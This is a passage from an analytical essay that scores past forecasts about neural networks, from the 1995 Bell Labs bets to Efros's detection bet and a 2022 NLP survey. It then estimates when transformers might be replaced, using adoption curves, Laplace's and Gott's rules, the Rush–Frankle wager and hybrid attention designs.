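The first column shows roughly where results stood at the deadline, and Efros lost the bet. In a revision of January 2016, the larger network passed R-CNN's score, even with R-CNN's box correction included (58.5%). This met the literal terms of the bet about 16 months after Efros made it, so the ratio of predicted to actual time was 0.75.

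That result did not settle whether labels matter, because the larger network did even better with labels. The fair test compares the same network with and without them. In 2019, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues cited the bet in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* and called the hope behind it unfulfilled. Their network learned to put shuffled pieces of photographs back in order. After training on 14 million unlabelled images, it scored 69.2% on PASCAL VOC 2007, against 70.5% for the same network trained on 1.3 million labelled ones. They called this a match, but the gap is about three times the typical variation between runs. When trained on the same 1.3 million images without labels, the network scored only 61.4%.

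A clear win came in November 2019, when *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reported that no earlier self-supervised method had matched its labelled counterpart on the usual PASCAL score, and that its own method beat the labelled version. A revised version of *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reported 76.6% without labels and 74.7% with them, though it chose the best network design for each separately. By this stricter standard, the change took about 62 months instead of 12, a ratio of 0.2.

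Efros was right about the direction but far too early. The wording of the forecast also mattered a great deal, because a bigger network could beat R-CNN's fixed result, while the standard of doing as well as with labels rose every time networks improved.

### The bets of 1995

Hinton's 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* describes two bets between Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks trained with back-propagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet against this, on the condition that he would also win if he found the theory first. Vapnik then bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

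Jackel lost his bet. In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi was still complaining to a leading machine learning conference that the field did not understand its own methods. Yann LeCun disagreed in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, but he argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory of them in the history of technology, which did not depend on a theory of the field's methods already existing. Jackel's ratio is therefore below 0.25.

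Vapnik was also wrong, although it depends on what counts as a big network. Banks had been using networks to read cheques since the 1990s, and Hinton mentions their wide use against credit card fraud. But Hinton also says that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on back-propagation by the late 1990s. A 2005 survey of machine learning researchers would probably have made Vapnik look right.

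Hinton blames computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, so in his view the obstacle was practical and had little to do with theory. LeCun puts more blame on researchers who demanded theory and so abandoned neural networks for more than ten years. Both had spent their careers on neural networks. Their accounts are compatible, because if researchers could not yet demonstrate what big networks could do, preferring methods with a good theory would have looked sensible.

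*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) includes two anecdotes from a 2021 interview. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, recalled building a neural network as a graduate student after a visit by Hinton around 1981. It learned a toy logic problem, but on the first real problem it ran for two days without settling on an answer, and the students gave up. The host remembered the computer scientist Daphne Koller saying in "maybe 2003" that neural networks led in handwriting recognition but were too ad hoc to focus on. Norvig's group drew a reasonable conclusion from the computers it had. Koller, as the host remembers it, knew which method was ahead but was wrong to dismiss it. Neither anecdote includes a dated forecast that could be scored for accuracy.

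### The Quora discussion of 2014

Bi's *Will Deep Learning take over Machine Learning, make other algorithms obsolete?* summarised a discussion on the question-and-answer site Quora in October 2014. In it, Jack Rae expected deep learning to push other learning algorithms to "near extinction". His evidence was that nobody seemed to have beaten it in the previous year on a dataset of more than 100 million rows.

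Even if that evidence was correct, it did not necessarily support the conclusion, because most datasets are far smaller. Twelve years later, boosted trees are still widely used on tabular data, and simple formulas are still competitive in forecasting. Pretrained networks first won on small tabular datasets, whereas Rae's evidence came from large datasets.

In the answer with the most votes, Jacob Steinhardt argued that simple methods such as logistic regression work just as well for many applications. That claim has held up. He also argued that specialists can use their knowledge of a problem to beat deep networks, with hidden Markov models for speech and wavelets (a hand-designed way of breaking up a signal) for images.

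By October 2014 both examples were out of date, since deep networks had clearly won in speech in 2011 and in image classification in 2012. The speech example was still half right, because the hybrid recognizers contained a hidden Markov model. Bi does not date the answers, however, and Steinhardt's may have been written earlier, since it refers to "deep belief networks", a term that was most common in the early years of the revival. An answer from before mid-2011 would have described the evidence fairly. It would also have had longer to collect votes, so the vote count is a poor measure of what readers believed in late 2014.

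### Who did best

The table gives the nine judgments in order of date. "Written" means that someone recorded the judgment before the outcome.

| Forecaster | Date | Written or recalled | Judgment | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackel | 1995 | Written | A theory of big networks by 2000 | Still missing in 2017 | below 0.25 |
| Vapnik | 1995 | Written | Nobody uses big networks in 2005 | Some commercial use continued | none |
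| Hinton | September 2014 | Recalled | Practical neural translation in five years or more | 2 years | 2.5 or more |
| Efros | September 2014 | Written | Detection without extra labels matches R-CNN in 1 year | 16 months, or 62 with the same network | 0.75, or 0.2 |
| Rae | by October 2014 | Written | Other algorithms nearly extinct | Not by late 2026 | none |
| Steinhardt | by October 2014 | Written | Older methods can win in speech and images | Networks had won by 2012 | none |
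| Hughes | February 2016 | Recalled | Neural Google Translate in 3 years | 9 months for the first languages | 4 |
| Dean | February 2016 | Recalled | The same by the end of the year | 9 months for the first languages | 1.1 |
| Schultz and colleagues | April 2021 | Written | Fundamental breakthroughs needed first | Clear win in 20 months | none |

The two people most closely tied to rival methods, Hughes and Vapnik, both underestimated neural networks. The people working on neural networks did not do consistently better. Dean's forecast was right, Hinton's was too slow, and Jackel's and Efros's were too fast. Malik won his bet against Efros, but it is usually easier to bet that something difficult will not happen within a year. Nobody in the table was a true outsider. The closest thing to an outside view is Lewis-Kraus's remark that people had predicted it would take another ten years for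 a computer to beat the best players at the board game Go, but Lewis-Kraus does not say who predicted this or when.

The kind of event being forecast may matter more than which side the forecaster was on. Hinton and Hughes underestimated how quickly a network that already translated fairly well would become a product. Efros and Jackel predicted too early a date for things that nobody had come close to doing. Once a prototype works, the remaining steps are mostly engineering, and a company can speed them up with money and people. Without a prototype, nobody can tell how many ideas are missing. The weather case does not fit this explanation neatly, because no network was close to the physical models in April 2021 and one caught up within a year.

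### What language researchers believed in 2022

Individual forecasts are weak evidence of what a whole field expected. The best evidence is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed with 32 statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least twice at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. More than half worked in the United States, and over a third had found the survey on Twitter.

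Respondents' largest error in predicting their colleagues' views was about scale. They expected 47% to agree that existing methods, given the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They underestimated support for two views about linguistics by 12 to 19 points. Half of respondents agreed that representations of language structure based on linguistic theory would be necessary for some important problems, and 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science.

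Few of these statements can be checked yet. The one about scale covers the rest of the century, the one about citations runs to 2030, and the one about linguistic structure has no deadline. A further 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, which can't be checked until 2032. So far the trend has gone against the half who thought linguistic structure necessary, because general language models that learn from raw text have taken over the yearly translation contest. That doesn't refute their claim, which was only that linguistic structure is necessary for some important problem.

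The predictions about colleagues' opinions can already be scored, and they were poor. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions missed by 20.9 percentage points on average. The most accurate group, who called themselves only slightly confident, missed by 18.5. Someone who answered "about half" every time would have missed by about 14.5 points on the 17 statements about the state of the field, scale, general AI and language understanding. The comparison is loose, because the respondents' errors cover all 32 statements, and opinion on the other 15 may have been more lopsided. But it suggests that researchers knew little about what their field as a whole believed. Later accounts of what "most experts" thought about neural networks in 2010 or 2020 rest on the same kind of impressions.

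### Which misjudgments people remember

Researchers seldom put forecasts in writing. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a magazine column that collects scientific bets from researchers. After three years, its editors reported that everyone approved of the idea but almost nobody offered a bet. They had also published ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and invited people to bet against them, but nobody did.

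Most of the surviving forecasts are known because somebody retold them, usually to make a point. Hinton used the 1995 bets to show students how wrong people had been about neural networks. Hughes's forecast of three years and Hinton's of five make Google's nine months more impressive, and Lewis-Kraus published both a month after the switch. The participants may have remembered them accurately, but a dull, correct forecast would probably not have made it into the article. People can also misremember a number in a way that improves the story, so the written judgments deserve more weight than the recalled ones.

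Retelling only the arguments about successful methods can badly distort the record of who was right. Suppose researchers propose 20 new methods and 4 of them replace an older one. A sceptic who doubts all 20 is right about 16 of them, or 80%, and an enthusiast who backs all 20 is right about 4, or 20%. If people later retell only the arguments about the four successes, the sceptic's score becomes 0 out of 4 and the enthusiast's becomes 4 out of 4.

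Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues were largely right to be sceptical of the recommendation networks they tested, but few accounts of deep learning's rise mention those networks. Lin was also right to be sceptical of the neural search papers that came before BERT, but Lin's essay is easy to retell as a sceptic's mistake.

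## Forecasting the next change of method

Transformers, the attention-based networks that took over the translation contest in 2018, are now the standard method for language and several other kinds of data. Forecasting their replacement means estimating when a better method will appear and how fast it will spread once it clearly outperforms them.

The history of deep learning is much more useful for forecasting how quickly a subfield will adopt a new method after a clear win than for forecasting when the next new method will appear. In the subfields with usable evidence, adoption lagged the clear win by about one to three years. The clear wins came anywhere from 2011 to 2025, but all of them came from one family of methods, so the ten subfields amount to little more than one observation of a new method appearing. The predictors that fit those wins, such as the availability of labels or a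 substitute for them, help to guess where a known method will win next, but not when a new one will be invented.

### How fast a winner spreads

A new method usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last groups change. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with that shape:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of contest entries that use the new method in year t, m is the midpoint, when the share reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

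ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − m)

The left side grows by k every year, so the shares from two different years are enough to find both unknowns. The share takes 2 ln 9 / k years, or about 4.4/k, to rise from 10% to 90%.

In the ImageNet classification task, 1 team of 6 used a convolutional network in 2012 and 16 of 18 did in 2013. The log-odds of using one rose from ln(1/5) = −1.61 to ln(16/2) = 2.08, so k is 3.69 per year. At that rate, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in 1.2 years and reaches 50% about five months after the 2012 contest. Other counts from the same contests give quite different results.

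| Contest years and counting rule | First share | Second share | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 2012–13, any network | 1 of 6 | 16 of 18 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet 2012–13, no hand-built features | 1 of 6 | 13 of 18 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet 2013–14, any network | 16 of 18 | 24 of 25 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| WMT 2016–17, if 90% were neural in 2017 | 14 of 86 | 90% | 3.8 | 1.1 |
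| WMT 2016–17, if 98% were neural in 2017 | 14 of 86 | 98% | 5.5 | 0.8 |

The four-year figure in the third row depends on a single team, from Isfahan, whose program did no better than guessing. Without that team, the 2014 share would be 100%, the left side of the formula would be infinite, and there would be no answer. The WMT rows need an assumed share because the accounts of 2017 give no exact figure, only that almost all entries were neural.

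Sampling error makes the estimate even less certain. If the ImageNet teams were a random sample of the groups that might have entered, the standard error of k is √(1/1 + 1/5 + 1/16 + 1/2) = 1.33, where the denominators are the numbers of teams with and without a network in each year. The 95% range for k is then 1.1 to 6.3, which puts the time from 10% to 90% between eight months and four years. Even that range is rough because there were so few teams.

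The formula also assumes that everybody eventually switches. A method that levels off at 60% can follow nearly the same early path as one that everybody adopts, and two early counts are not enough to distinguish them. The counts therefore narrow a forecast hardly more than the old lags do.

### When a winner appears

The crudest forecast of arrival uses only how long the incumbent has lasted. Two simple rules turn that length into a probability.

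Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial and initially assumes that every yearly chance of replacement between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without a replacement, the chance of one within the next h years is h/(n + h + 1). Transformers have led the translation contest for 8 years, so the rule gives a 5/14 chance, or about 36%, of replacement within 5 years.

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a different assumption, that the present falls at a random point in the incumbent's period of dominance. If the incumbent has been dominant for 8 years, that period ends within 5 more years only if more than 8/13 of it has already passed. The probability of this is 5/13, or about 38%.

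Most of the gap between the rules comes from the time unit. Laplace's rule gives 60/157, or 38.2%, when time is counted in months, and its result approaches Gott's figure as the unit shrinks. The unit matters more when the leading method has not led for long. For a method that has led for one year, Laplace's rule gives a chance of replacement in the next year of 1/3 counted in years and 12/25, or 48%, counted in months.

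Counting from the transformer paper of June 2017 instead of the 2018 contest lowers Gott's figure modestly, from 38% to 34%. The definition of the incumbent method affects the figure much more.

| Incumbent | Leading since | Years | Laplace, next 5 years | Gott, next 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks of any kind, in speech | 2011 | 15 | 24% | 25% |
| Transformers, in translation | 2018 | 8 | 36% | 38% |
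| General language models, in translation | 2024 | 2 | 63% | 71% |

All three rows describe methods in use today, and a single system can belong to all of them.

Neither rule uses any information about rivals. Laplace's starting assumption implies an average yearly chance of replacement of one half before any evidence, which hardly anybody would accept. Gott's assumption fails if people ask about a replacement mainly when rivals look strong. His rule also gives very wide ranges. After 8 years, the 95% interval for the time remaining runs from two and a half months to 312 years.

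If GMM-HMM speech recognizers became dominant in 1990, Gott's rule applied in 2009 would have given a 21% chance of replacement within five years. Deep networks won clearly two years later. Recurrent networks had led the translation contest for a year by its 2017 edition, so the rule would have given a 50% chance of replacement within another year, and transformers then took over. Because both methods were replaced, these cases cannot show how often the rule would produce false alarms.

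### The Rush–Frankle wager

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech have bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle said yes and Rush said no. The bet already appears in the show notes to a 2022 podcast episode (Potts, 2022).

Metaculus (2024) hosts a question on whether transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on the wager's date. In November 2025 its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%, up from 72% in October 2024. A play-money market on Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*, uses the wager's wording. It stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026, with 129 traders.

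Gott's rule gives an 8% chance that transformers will be replaced in the nine months from April 2026 to the deadline. Forecasters on Metaculus gave transformers better odds than this crude prior does, and traders on Manifold gave them much worse odds. The traders probably did not expect a technical upheaval that soon. In April, traders in another Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, put the chance of a loss of dominance at only 15%, over a period a year longer. Only six people had traded there, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that much of the doubt about the wager concerned its wording.

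The wording is hard to apply because many recent models are hybrids. In full attention, a model compares each new token, or word piece, with every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length, as it does with the rows of a table. Linear attention replaces the growing list of earlier tokens with a summary S of fixed size. In its simplest form,

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, and o_t = S_t q_t

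The model multiplies each key by its value, adds the results into one summary, and looks up a value by taking the dot product of the summary with a query. Suppose it stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The summary is (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). Looking up the first key now returns 11 instead of 5, because the two keys overlap. Full attention keeps both entries and can still single out the first.

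Hybrids therefore use layers that need less computation for most of the network and keep a few that can look up individual tokens. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 among such models, though in some of them the less expensive layers process only a recent window of text and keep no summary of earlier text.

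Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 layers that attend to all the preceding text, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In November its successor, K3.1 Pro, replaced those 24 layers with sparse attention, in which a learned index picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. K2-Horizon, another open model, uses full attention in every layer. Whether each of these models counts as a transformer depends on the rule used to classify them.

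| Rule for calling a model a transformer | K2-Horizon | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of any kind, linear included, does most of the mixing between tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Some layers can look up individual tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Some layers use full attention | yes | yes | no |
| Most layers can look up individual tokens | yes | no | no |

People use rules from both ends of this table. Manifold's market on the first artificial general intelligence, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, uses the first rule. A trader on another Manifold market called hybrids the leading candidates for a new architecture. On the wager itself, one trader asked Rush about mixtures of experts, which activate only a few of many sub-networks for each token, and reported that they count as transformers if each expert is a transformer. Another trader brought up hybrids,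 but neither bettor gave a ruling in that discussion.

Frankle probably wins under a lenient rule, but a strict rule could make the outcome hard to determine. On its release, Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It led on some individual benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids like Kimi K3. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* will not resolve until the developer discloses the design.

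The best count of hybrids, in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), covers only published designs. The paper classifies 58 releases from 14 model families. None of the 6 releases from 2022–23 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024–25 and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to 22 September.

If the last two shares are placed at the middle of their periods, about 1.4 years apart, then k = 0.8 and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 5.4 years, much slower than for ImageNet or WMT. The 95% range for k just includes zero, so the counts do not quite rule out a flat share of hybrids. Tan and colleagues also chose the releases by hand and did not weight them by use.

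By this count, uniform designs lost their majority in 2026. Yet all 11 leading open models that Tan and colleagues examined in September could still look up individual tokens. The switch is past its midpoint if "replacement" means moving away from uniform designs, but it has not begun if the word means giving up the ability to look up individual tokens.

### Replacement or gradual change

Several prominent people expect a real successor. According to Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is betting on a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on the recurrent networks before them. Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's firmest believers in large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), no longer thinks it has led to general intelligence. Tworek has turned to next-generation architectures,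 the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of the company Pathway, wants models that learn from experience and reason without writing words, a programme described by Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*

These statements are weak evidence, partly because Altman and Stamirowska run companies that would gain from a successor. A stronger argument is that attention needs a lot of computation and memory. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation must grow with the square of the text's length unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. Dubach also estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to store what it has read of a million-token text. If these demands are built into attention, better engineering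 can reduce them but not remove them, and a design that needs less has a chance to replace it.

But a related proof counts against a full replacement of transformers. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) shows that any method that runs in less than quadratic time must be less accurate than even a transformer with one layer and one attention head on tasks that involve finding similar documents. Transformers take quadratic time because they compare every token with every other, and some tasks need all of those comparisons. Only experiments can measure how much accuracy a faster method loses on ordinary text.

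Ai2, a non-profit research institute, compared its hybrid model with a transformer token by token. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, as well as words that depend on following the story, such as pronouns that refer to a particular person. It had almost no advantage on words that repeated an earlier passage.

Linear layers also do poorly on chains of lookups. If Ana reports to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Dev, finding the person three levels above Ana takes three lookups, each depending on the last. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves for a task of this kind that even exponentially more linear layers add little to what the full-attention layers can do. Results like these explain why developers keep some full or sparse attention, but they do not rule out a third design that is good at both jobs.

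The best evidence that hybrids can outperform full attention comes from *Kimi Linear*, an October 2025 technical report from the developer Moonshot. It presents its hybrid as the first to do so in fair comparisons, on short texts as well as long ones. Moonshot built both models, so the full-attention baseline may have been weaker than it could have been. The company did spend its own money building Kimi K3 on the same design, which suggests that it trusts the result.

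Researchers who expect gradual change can point to many failed challengers to the transformer. Gwern, the pseudonymous author of a large bibliography on the subject, concluded in mid-2023 that no variant had displaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) thought pure attention could be challenged, particularly in specialised uses and on small devices. But according to Dubach, they found no attention-free model in the top ten of any benchmark.

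Tan and colleagues see designs diversifying, with no single one taking over. Some developers have gone back to older designs. MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved from a hybrid with linear attention to full attention throughout, and then to a mixture of full and sparse attention.

Current evidence favors the view that the change will be gradual. The strongest challengers keep the established method as a component, as the hybrid speech recognizers of 2011 did, and no design without token lookup has yet been competitive among the largest models. In speech recognition, seven years separated the clear win for the partial switch from the clear win for the full one, so a partial switch now may not mean that a full one is close.

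Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper and among the people best placed to judge what comes next, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 (Moyo 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). His job there is to explore new architectures and to keep developing the transformer, according to the Chinese financial journalist 龙 in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*.

### Whether past lags still apply

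The lags of one to three years come from a period when trying a new method was cheap. In 2013 a team could enter the ImageNet contest after two days of training on one graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few organisations can afford to train a model that large. A trader on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* doubted that the leading laboratories would spend that much on a new design. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes a network with a learned long-term memory that worked at about 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of a leading model. Such a design could outperform existing ones in every small test and still not be trained at full scale for years.

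The wait can be short. Moonshot's Kimi Linear had 48 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 followed nine months later with almost 60 times as many.

Developers can also convert a trained transformer instead of training a new model from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes the task as choosing which layers keep full attention, replacing the rest with linear attention, and then training a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Keeping full attention in 12 layers of a 48-layer network allows about 70 billion arrangements, so these methods estimate how much each layer matters instead of trying them all. Tan and colleagues list several conversion methods published since 2024, including one that needs no further training.

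The lag before a successor to the transformer spreads depends on whether it can inherit a transformer's weights through conversion. If it can, it will spread with little new training, much as the speech hybrids did by reusing old recognizers. Otherwise, developers will have to justify a full training run first, and the lag could easily exceed three years.

Fewer decision-makers also make the smooth logistic curve a poor model. The 11 leading open models in the September comparison come from only seven model families, so one developer's decision moves the share of families by 14 percentage points. Four such decisions would make a majority, and they could come within months of one another. Google Translate is a small precedent, since its director stopped all work on the old system about six weeks after hearing the proposal for a neural one. Concentration can also delay a switch. Most teams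 using neural networks in the 2013 ImageNet contest were new to the task, but such newcomers cannot easily outnumber established groups when entry costs this much.

AI systems now do part of machine learning research. Kimi (2026) reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. Kernels are the low-level routines that make a network run fast on a particular chip, and a new design usually starts without good ones. Language researchers cited the lack of good software as one reason unfashionable methods died out, so making kernels easier to write should help new methods spread sooner.

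AI-run research could also bring a successor sooner by proposing and testing more designs. In that case the Laplace and Gott figures would be too low, because they rest on eight years of research done mostly by people. But the same systems can also improve transformers, which raises the standard a rival has to beat, and every serious test still needs a lot of computing. One trader on the wager market sold a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly give up on new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning.

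These changes do not all push the same way, so they justify a wider range for the next lag, from a few months to well over three years, more than a new central estimate. AI-run research could easily shift the estimated arrival time by more than the difference between any two of the prior calculations above.

### Early signs

Several measurements would show a change of method before a majority of developers had switched.

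- **Models without token lookup.** None of the 11 leading open models in September 2026 did without it. The first to join such a list would be a competitive result for a full replacement.
- **The ratio of linear layers to lookup layers.** It is about 3 to 1 in Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and the largest Qwen3.8 model, and K3.1 Pro left it unchanged. Jamba, a hybrid from 2024, used about 7 to 1. A move to that level among leading models would mean that developers had found ways to need less attention.
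- **Comparisons at several sizes.** The most useful test would train a rival and a well-tuned transformer with equal computing at three or four sizes, in a laboratory that did not invent the rival. A lead that grows with size would matter more than a large lead at one billion parameters.
- **Exact repetition.** Ai2's hybrid lost nearly all its advantage on repeated passages. A rival that beat transformers there, with the same computing and without a lookup layer, would remove one of the main reasons for keeping attention.
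- **Returns to full attention.** MiniMax has gone back once. If other developers follow after training large hybrids, the hybrids' gains are probably smaller than the published comparisons suggest.
- **The next count of hybrids.** The curve fitted to the figures of Tan and colleagues predicts a share of about 80% among releases in 2027. A share still near this year's 63% would suggest that hybrids are levelling off as one option among several.
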